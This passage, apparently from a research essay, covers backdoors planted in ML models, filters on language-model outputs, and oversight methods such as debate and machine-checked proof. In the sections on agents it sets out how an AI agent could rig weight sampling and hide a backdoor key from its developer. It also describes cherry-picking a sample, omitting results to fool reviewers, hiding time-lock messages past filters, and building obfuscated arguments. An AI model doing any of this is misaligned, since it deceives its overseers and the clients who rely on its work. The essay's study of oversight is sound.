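CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest versions of NIST's lattice standards with the structured-lattice attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while older attacks would need vastly fewer. The attack's advantage appears only as each structured component of the lattice gets larger, but NIST's standards fix each component's size at 256 and add components to increase security.

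CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of ETH, run on ordinary computers, and take slightly less than exponential time. It recommends that AI companies publish their failures too, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort each attempt took. Such records would also be useful evidence about how hard planted problems are.

### The undisclosed weaknesses and digital signatures

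The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December are in other parts of cryptography. According to the joint statement, they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They could matter most for the results in the table that use digital signatures. If Cloudflare's Matthew Prince is right to suspect elliptic curves, the affected schemes might include Ed25519, the earlier example for the signature backdoor.

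In that case, someone who could read the model's weights might be able to forge a signature and trigger the backdoor. A client who could only submit inputs would still not find the backdoor, because forging a signature requires the verification key, which is in the weights.

The trainer could also switch to another signature scheme, since the theorem holds for any secure one. The smallest version of NIST's lattice-based standard, ML-DSA, has signatures of 19,360 bits instead of 512. Hiding one in the photograph from the earlier example would change about 9,700 of its 150,528 brightness values by one step each, instead of about 256, but the change would still be invisible.

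### Impractical algorithms and small instances

The refutation of ETH and the attack on structured lattices show that an assumption can fail without helping anyone in practice. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be too slow to be useful. In the example with the planted group of 150, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would need about five years just to list every trio.

A problem can stay hard for large inputs while particular small cases become easy. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest key size from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, or from 585 years to less than five minutes at a billion operations a second. It still takes exponential time, so larger keys remain impractical to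 break, but a trainer who had used the smallest key in a signature backdoor would no longer be the only one able to activate it.

The planted clique of 200 in a network of a million is a similar case. The conjecture applies to cliques far smaller than √n, but 200 is a fifth of √n. Polynomial-time algorithms can find cliques that are any fixed fraction of √n, though the exponent rises as the fraction shrinks. Kunisky and Mao's figures imply that finding a clique of 200 would take roughly n^3.25, or 3 × 10¹⁹, steps, ignoring constants. At a billion steps a second, that would take one machine about 1,000 years, or a million machines about nine hours.

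For backdoors, the size of the secret is the important number, and it was small in the cosine backdoors that Collins and colleagues built. Before relying on such a backdoor, an attacker would have to estimate how much computation the best known attack on it would take at the exact sizes used, as cryptographers do when they choose key lengths.

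## When the results apply to long outputs from an AI system

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, now produce models, programs and research reports too long for anyone to check in full. Whoever receives one is in a similar position to the pension fund with its CDOs or the bank with its loan classifier. Whether the proofs about hidden tampering apply depends on how closely the output resembles the objects in the proofs.

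### The two proofs compared

The cosine backdoor is the closest counterpart of the booby trap, because in both cases the checker can examine the whole product.

| | Booby trap in derivatives (2009) | Cosine backdoor (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tampers | The bank that assembles the CDOs | The company that trains the classifier |
| Honest product | Pools filled at random | A classifier whose hidden weights are random normal numbers |
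| What is hidden | A group of pools overloaded with lemons | Layers in the weights along a secret direction |
| What only the tamperer knows | Which classes are lemons and which pools are overloaded | The backdoor key |
| What the tamperer gains | Whatever the buyers lose | The power to change the classifier's answers |
| What the checker may see | The contents of every pool | Every weight and all the training data |

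The bank needs its secret only while it fills the pools. It could then forget which pools it had rigged and still profit when the loans defaulted. But the trainer needs the key after delivery, whenever someone wants a decision changed.

### Conditions that both proofs need

Both proofs compare the tampered product with honest ones made by a known random process. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* uses random pooling as its standard, following the traditional view that banks make CDOs by throwing together diverse assets. Goldwasser and colleagues use the training procedure the client asked for.

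The results apply only if the producer controls the random choices and knows something that the checker does not. For example, the bank could not plant a trap if someone else drew the pools after the bank had numbered its loans.

The hidden structure has to be large enough to have a real effect but too small to find, and at realistic sizes it can be hard to meet both requirements. In the example portfolio, the most harmful trap that the detection condition allows costs buyers about 28 units out of 4,250 promised. A ReLU backdoor weak enough to escape a simple check of the weights gives the key holder almost no advantage over an outsider.

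The results apply only when the checker has just the finished object and a realistic amount of computing power. Someone who watched the construction, or required proof that the trainer had followed the agreed steps with honestly generated random numbers, would have evidence that the results don't account for. Debate and formal proof also require the producer to supply more than the finished object.

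The signature backdoor does not need a known random process, but it stays hidden only from checkers who cannot read the classifier.

### A model trained by an AI agent

The proofs apply directly when an AI agent trains a model, since they don't assume a human trainer. An agent that writes the code for drawing the initial weights controls the randomness, and Collins and colleagues needed only ordinary Python libraries to rig it. The proofs are still limited to the same types of model, so the white-box proofs do not cover a language model trained in the usual way.

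An agent may also have less privacy than an outside contractor. A developer that runs the agent on its own computers can keep every file the agent writes, including the code that sampled the weights. The agent would have to disguise that code and store the key where it or an accomplice, but not the developer, could find it later. No proof covers these steps. A developer that keeps no records and looks only at the finished weights is in the same position as the bank that hired Snoogle.

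### A large program

The white-box proofs rely on a known random process that generates the honest version, and no such process is known for programs. Two competent programmers writing the same payroll system will choose different structures, names and libraries, and nobody can state the probability of each choice. The proofs therefore do not apply to someone reading the source code. That reader may still miss a malicious change, but no theorem shows that the change is undetectable.

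The signature backdoor does apply to programs written by an AI agent, because a classifier is a program. An agent could add a signature check to the payroll system that makes it approve any payment accompanied by a valid signature. A customer who could only use the system online would never find the check. A programmer who read the code could find it but could not trigger it. If every supplier obfuscated its programs in the way Kalavasis and colleagues assume, even the programmer could not tell whether the check was there. However, obfuscation of that strength is far from practical.

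Some programs also contain numbers that are supposed to be random, such as the fixed parameters of an encryption scheme. There is a known way to generate these numbers honestly, but whoever chose them might hold a secret about them. An auditor could reasonably ask where they came from, even if the rest of the program had no random parts.

### A long research report

The proofs apply less directly to a research report, because there is no known process for producing honest reports and the reader cannot run a report to see what it does. Also, a buyer of CDOs wants to know whether the bank filled the pools fairly, while a reader wants to know whether the report's conclusions are true, and an honest author can get them wrong.

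Individual steps in the research may come closer. Suppose an agent has 10,000 customer interviews, half of them favourable, and has to summarize a random 500. An honest sample contains 250 favourable interviews, give or take 11. If the agent has read all 10,000, it can replace 11 unfavourable interviews in the sample with favourable ones, raising the favourable share from 50% to 52%. The client could not distinguish this from chance, much as a buyer of derivatives cannot tell that one pool has a few extra lemons.

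However, the agent relies on ordinary sampling error, not on a hard computational problem, so it can only make small changes. If it swapped in 50 favourable interviews, anyone who knew the overall share of favourable interviews would notice. The client can also prevent the problem by drawing the sample itself.

### What checking a sample can find

People who cannot read everything usually check part of it. For example, human reviewers read only 33 of the 86 papers that the automated system ScientistTwo produced, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

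Suppose an output has 10,000 parts, 10 of them are bad, and a checker examines 500 at random. If the checker can recognize a bad part by looking at it alone, the chance of finding at least one is about 40%. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the chance that a check of b parts out of n misses all f bad ones:

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b parts from n. For large n this is close to e^(−bf/n), which puts the chance of a catch at 39%.

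A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the whole output is clean. If the checker initially thinks the output is equally likely to have 10 bad parts or none, a clean sample raises the probability of none from 50% to about 63%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 bad parts, the checker would have to examine about 2,600 parts.

Longer outputs are harder to check if the number of serious errors stays the same. With 10 bad parts in 100,000, the same 500 checks find a bad one 5% of the time. Bańka and Chudziak tested this with sets of factual claims whose truth was known. Each unreliable set contained two false or unsupported claims, and a simulated checker checked five claims from each set. The unreliable sets passed 22% of the time when they had 10 claims and 88% when they had 80.

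If the number of errors grows in proportion to the output's length, the chance of finding one in a sample of fixed size stays about the same. Sampling works worst when a long argument depends on a single mistaken step. Someone who reads 5% of the argument has a 5% chance of reading that step.

The calculation assumes that the checker recognizes every bad part they examine. If they recognized only half, their chance of catching one in the example would fall from 40% to 22%.

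Some faults in a long output can be found only by comparing its parts. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, mentions nonexistent citations and descriptions of methods that do not match the code. A checker can look up a citation on its own, but has to compare the description of a method with the code. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only looks for each number somewhere in the agent's files would therefore accept almost all of them.

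A checker can catch these misplaced numbers by tracing each one to the result it is supposed to describe. A buyer looking for a booby trap has nothing similar to check against, because every loan in a rigged pool is genuine and correctly listed, and the buyer doesn't know which pools to compare.

Sampling makes the tampering even harder to detect. If 80 of the 1,000 pools in the example are rigged, comparing every pair of pools produces a signal of about 2,000 against chance variation of about 16,000. A random sample of 50 pools contains about four rigged ones, and comparing every pair in it produces a signal of about 5 against chance variation of about 800. Relative to chance variation, the signal in the sample is 20 times weaker.

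### A proof about filtering a model's outputs

One result about filters, the programs that screen what goes into or comes out of a language model, does apply to text. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses the outputs of a given model as the standard, which avoids the need to define an honest text. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so its outputs do come from a known random process.

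The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of work to solve. In the original version, the maker multiplies two secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n together with a starting number r. A solver has to start with r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The maker can take a shortcut by dividing 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1) and raising r to the power of the remainder.

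For example, if p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 33, and dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 2 × 10 leaves a remainder of 4. The solution is 2⁴ = 16. Someone who did not know the factors would have to square ten times to get the same answer. With primes of realistic size and a t of one trillion, the maker would still need only a few thousand multiplications.

A dishonest model hides a puzzle in a text by using the puzzle in place of the random bits that select its words. For instance, the model might choose a word with probability one quarter whenever the next two bits are 00. The puzzle is scrambled enough to pass for random bits, so the text passes for an ordinary output of the honest model. Anyone who knows the honest model's probabilities can recover the bits from the words.

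Long texts have more room for this. If each word used one random bit, a puzzle with a 2,048-bit n would need more than 4,000 words, because the text has to contain both n and r.

The theorem about outputs is that for every language model M, there is another model M′ and a measure of harm such that the outputs of M′ are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the outputs of M. M′ is about as fast as M, and the theorem holds even for filters that run for longer than either model.

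In the proof, t is so large that no efficient program can solve the puzzle. The measure of harm represents the output's eventual consequences in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. Evaluating the measure can take any amount of computation, including solving the puzzle, and the output's rating depends on the message inside.

### What the filtering result assumes

The theorem requires time-lock puzzles to exist. The original kind would fail if factoring became easy, a more serious concern after the undisclosed weaknesses announced in December 2026. Ball and colleagues point out that quantum computers would also break the original kind, but that newer puzzles rely on a version of learning with errors instead.

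The harm must also be hard to judge, since otherwise a filter could judge it. A revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending excluding certain clients. But the theorem does not show that this plan would be hard to judge. An analyst with the client records could apply the plan's rules and see whom they excluded.

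The theorem's harmful outputs are harmful only because they contain a message that no efficient process can read, whereas text usually does harm through people or programs that act on it. A hidden message to an accomplice who already has the key is a more plausible danger, but secret communication is a different problem from a report with a false conclusion. The theorem shows that no filter can work for every conceivable model and every kind of harm, but it does not show how well filters work on the models and harms that exist.

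Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filtering prompts, in which the model itself solves the puzzle and follows the instruction inside. This version requires a model that looks for puzzles in its prompts, but it doesn't require an unusual measure of harm. The filter must use much less computation than the model, a condition also given in lecture notes from MIT (2026).

They conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's weights. Auditors might then find the part of the model that builds or solves the puzzles, which is hidden from a filter outside the model. But the white-box backdoors show that reading the weights is not always enough.

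### Ordinary errors and the reviewers of today

Ordinary errors are not cryptographically hidden. An agent that misreads a table or divides by the wrong total has not hidden the mistake behind a computationally hard problem, so the proofs give no reason to think that a careful checker could not find it.

A related objection is that reviewers fail long before theoretical limits matter. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and models judge research proposals written by AI. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

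Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall agreement did not improve after the discussions, when it was 49%. But agreement was 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

Baig and colleagues built their test from 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was confident in the choice. Other researchers agreed with those choices about 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models did no better than chance.

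The study measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. With so few pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Even so, the low agreement suggests that an agent could promote a poor proposal without hiding anything in it.

Models do better when a proposal has a definite flaw. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published papers and changed about 2% of each design's text to introduce a methodological flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rivals. Models then had to choose between the original and the altered design. The best models chose correctly 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 78% to 79% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

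Those scores probably understate how well models detect such flaws, because the test left out pairs that were easy for several models, and an estimated 14% of the remaining pairs were invalid. But a reviewer normally has no sound version of the design to compare it with. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that only one of 79 human reviews in a conference experiment identified an inserted flaw.

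If the flaws had been computationally undetectable, no efficient model could have done noticeably better than a coin toss in a single comparison. Better reviewers can therefore catch more ordinary flaws, but not more undetectable ones. Combining reviewers also helps with ordinary flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93.

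The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is a problem for the first objection, because an agent that wanted to mislead its readers would only have to deceive the reviewers it actually faces, so it could leave out an inconvenient result instead of using cryptography.

An agent's working files can help auditors find some problems that are hidden in the finished paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden methodological failures in research by two AI systems. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With records of how the systems had done the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

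## Ways to check work that is too long to inspect (2018–2026)

Inspecting a finished object is the weakest way to check it. Records of how it was made can help, and a checker can do better still by demanding evidence that is easy to verify or by asking questions the producer cannot predict.

### Questions the producer cannot predict

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking a written proof to reading a book, because the reader cannot ask the author anything. In an interactive proof, the checker can ask the prover questions.

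Suppose a colour-blind checker has two balls that look identical to the checker, and a prover claims that their colours differ. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the checker that the colours differ, even though the checker can't see the difference.

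Every interactive proof must meet two conditions. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of a true claim (completeness), and no prover, however powerful, may have more than a small chance of convincing the checker of a false one (soundness). Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such proofs exist for every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation.

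One of those problems is whether a portfolio of derivatives is free of booby traps, so an honest bank could in principle prove its innocence by answering questions. But Shamir's theorem assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power. A real bank with only the portfolio to work from would face the same obstacle as with written certificates, because if the bank could answer the questions, a buyer could too, and could then test for traps by playing both parts.

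### Verifying a trained model

A client can measure a model's accuracy with a modest number of examples, but this doesn't show whether a better model was possible. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, that may be the best any classifier of its type can do, or the trainer may have done a poor job. To find out, the client would normally have to train another model.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff asked in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021) whether a trainer could prove to a client that a model is good. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), which builds on their work, calls this PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. The client and the trainer agree on a family of models, and the client should accept a model only if it is nearly as accurate as the best in the family. The aim is for the client to need fewer examples than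 the trainer, or examples that are easier to obtain.

For some families of models, checking a trained model is easier than training it. If the best model is a weighted sum of a few parities, the trainer may need labels for inputs it chooses, while the client can check the result with random examples. For at least one other family, checking takes about as many examples as training.

The guarantee covers only accuracy. A classifier with the signature backdoor gives the usual answer to practically every ordinary input, so it would pass.

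### Models that prove each answer

A client who cannot trust a model can require a proof of every answer. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced "self-proving models", which learn to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a fixed program that people write by hand, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

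For example, suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It can prove this by supplying the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any common divisor of 1,071 and 462 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 21.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the guarantee as having standard soundness but weaker completeness. The verifier will almost never accept a wrong answer, whatever the input and however the trainer built the model. But the model only has to prove its correct answers on average, so it may fail on some inputs.

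This removes the need to look for a backdoor. A trigger could still make the model give a wrong answer or no valid proof, but the verifier would reject the result. The protection covers only questions whose answers a program can verify, and nobody can write a program to verify whether a loan applicant deserves credit.

### Debate between two AI systems

Human judgement is difficult to include in an interactive proof because the classical methods need a precise mathematical definition of every step in a computation, and a person's judgement is a black box that the checker can consult but not analyze. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult a black box.

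In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person with much less computing power judges which is right. Irving and his colleagues proved that debate can settle every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Unlike Shamir's theorem, theirs still holds when the computation consults a black box.

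A long sum shows how debate saves the judge time. Suppose one system claims that a million invoices add up to $80 million, but the true total is $79 million. It has to give a subtotal for each half of the invoices, and at least one subtotal must be wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, and the first system has to split that half the same way. After 20 halvings, the dispute concerns a single invoice, which the judge can read. The same method works for an argument of a million steps if the first system states what it has established by the midpoint of each disputed part.

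Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. For a computation with a million logic gates, one debater writes down the value of every gate and the other points to a gate that is wrong. The judge reads that gate's 20-bit address and three more bits, for its output and two inputs. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the error.

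### Obfuscated arguments

An honest debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but not know where the error is. Beth Barnes and Christiano encountered this in 2020, when they ran debates between people about physics problems, and named it the obfuscated arguments problem.

A dishonest debater can create such an argument with elementary logic. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one claim is false, but the opponent can't tell which. The debater can then defend each claim with another, slightly different pair, and repeat the process. After 20 rounds, the argument rests on about a million claims, only one of which is false.

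The opponent has to guess which half to attack in every round, so only about one debate in a million reaches the false claim. In the rest, the judge sees a correct step and rules for the dishonest debater. The dishonest debater needs no secret knowledge, whereas a bank that tampers with a derivative has to know which loans are bad.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on factoring. A debater claims that a very large number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The opponent therefore knows that one of the interval claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

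A judge who distrusted all arguments of this kind could reject honest ones, since an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can always say that such an argument must contain a mistake. The factoring example does look suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano found physics arguments that they could not distinguish from honest ones.

### Doubly-efficient debate

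The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem by requiring the first debater to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can then search all the steps and point out a false one, and the judge checks only that step.

The theorem covers any argument that a person could verify by reading all T of its steps. The honest debater's work is roughly proportional to T, and the number of human judgements needed does not grow with T. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge must also be able to question separate copies of each debater that cannot see the rest of the debate, much as police question suspects separately. (*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) traces this comparison to the original paper on proofs with several provers.)

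The theorem also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. These judgements may be random, since people may answer the same question differently, but the conclusion must not be too sensitive to their probabilities. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most a small amount, the probability of the conclusion must change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows as K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below √T.

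In the paper's example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would agree that the study is flawed. If the opponent disputes this prediction, the judge asks human raters and compares their answers with it.

The number of raters doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million answers about the disputed step when K is 1. A more careful design could probably use far fewer.

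Writing out every step can also be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short in a form AI systems can judge but far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol again uses arguments that nobody writes out in full, but the opponent no longer has to find the error. One system, the prover, divides its claim into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims, challenges its estimate as too high or too low, and divides that claim in the same way. A person judges the claim reached in the last round.

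Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and the prover's reward is proportional to that error. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point. The prover therefore gets very little reward for obfuscation.

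The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts, which need different assumptions:

- An honest prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator if it can correctly answer every smaller claim and its argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.
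- For any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the average reward low, even if the argument is unstable and the prover hides the flaw. This estimator may need considerably more computation than the prover. With q smaller claims per round, the amount grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two claims but about 10 billion for ten.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure a correct result on each one. The proof also establishes only that a suitable estimator exists. It builds one with a procedure that requires knowing the correct answers, so developers can't simply run that procedure and would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator that works as well.

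Stability is the most restrictive assumption. In a strict chain of reasoning, a mistake in either half ruins the conclusion, so ρ is 2. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. A million-step chain takes 20 halvings, so it needs about a million debates, which is no better than checking steps at random.

Arguments with redundant evidence do much better. Suppose each claim rests on three true claims, any two of which are enough to support it. At least two of the three would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 1.5. Thirteen rounds cover about 1.6 million basic claims, but 1.5¹³ is only about 195. Arora and colleagues proposed the same structure, a tree of majorities, for derivatives.

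The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it also means that an honest prover cannot win with a long proof in which every step matters.

### Checking robust arguments without an opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning it would not change if a small fraction ε of the human judgements behind it were wrong. In the version that is secure against efficient provers, the checker then has to confirm about 1/ε judgements, ignoring constants.

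Random sampling is far more informative when a conclusion can tolerate some errors. Suppose a report depends on 10,000 judgements, and its conclusion would survive up to 100 errors. The conclusion could then be false only if more than 100 judgements were wrong, and checking 500 at random would find at least one of those errors over 99% of the time, compared with about 40% if only ten were wrong.

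The checker must also verify that these were the right judgements to ask for, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. In one of the protocols, the prover first sends a checksum of the full list of questions and answers, so that it cannot change the list after learning which entries the checker will examine. The prover then uses an interactive proof to show that each question follows from the earlier answers.

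Some robustness is necessary. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults a black box. If the conclusion depends on every answer from the black box being right, the checker may have to confirm them all.

### Tests of debate in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether debate helps judges in practice. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges, 507 people and several AI models, chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. In a comparison condition, the judge instead questioned a single adviser who argued for one of the statements. The table gives the share of correct choices.

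| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, after a debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly improved human judges' accuracy, but individual judges still did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy started below 50% partly because, by design, about half of them held a false belief about the general topic. Results for AI judges were mixed.

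The way a debater presents an argument can also mislead people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges who relied on physical evidence were more accurate, but that no style of reasoning protected them from arguments designed to exploit their biases. The theorems mostly assume that the judge checks the last step correctly, so their guarantees do not cover such mistakes.

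*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores in three of five pairings of models. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. A single criticism provided nearly all the benefit and further rounds added nothing measurable, so the improvement came from having a capable critic rather than from narrowing a long argument step by step.

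Debate may be more useful for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic, its accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the correct answers brought accuracy to 77.3%.

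The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long responses. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, although these could also keep the critic from explaining a real error.

These problems were all short enough for the judge to read in full, so the experiments do not show whether debate works on arguments of a million steps, or whether prover-estimator debate defeats obfuscation in practice.

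### Machine-checked proof

To use a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes a claim and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. This requires no opponent or judge, and it works regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. Provided that Lean itself works correctly, an AI system could not get it to accept a false statement by hiding something in a million-line proof.

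But people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by showing that 3-SAT puzzles do not need exponential time. Lean checked the AI-generated proof, so nobody had to follow it line by line to know that the formal statement was true. Szeider then compared that statement with the claim in the paper.

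He found that it correctly expressed the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the algorithm's running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is still below exponential, so the machine-checked proof refutes the hypothesis. The paper's stronger bound relied on its written proof.

A small error in a formal statement can matter much more. The refutation has to show that one algorithm is fast for puzzles of every size. If the statement were instead that for every size there is some fast algorithm, it would be trivially true, because an algorithm for puzzles of one size could contain a table of all the answers. Lean would accept a proof of this statement too, and only a reader who noticed the change in word order would realize that it was irrelevant to the hypothesis.

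The theory of debate offers two more examples. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used Lean to check their theorem about random human judgements, but the formal version generates randomness differently and has different constants. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal constants. An early version of the theorem about prover-estimator debate was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake. Lean would have rejected the faulty derivation, but it could not have checked whether the new definition fits the arguments people make in practice.

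### Work without a formal specification

Machine-checked proof is most useful when people can write down exactly what they want. For a payroll system, a client could require that no payment goes out unless two managers have approved it. A program with a hidden signature check that bypasses approval would break this rule, so there could be no valid proof that the program follows it. The client would not have to find the signature check or even read the program.

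The proof would cover only the rules the client thought to include. If none of them concerned privacy, a program that leaked salaries could still pass.

There may be no complete set of rules for checking a legal contract or a research report, because whether a clause is fair or a study has a serious flaw depends on human judgement. The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggests dividing such work, with Lean proofs for the mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. In a report on customer interviews, for instance, a program could confirm that the percentages follow from the data, but a person would have to judge whether the interviews support the report's advice.
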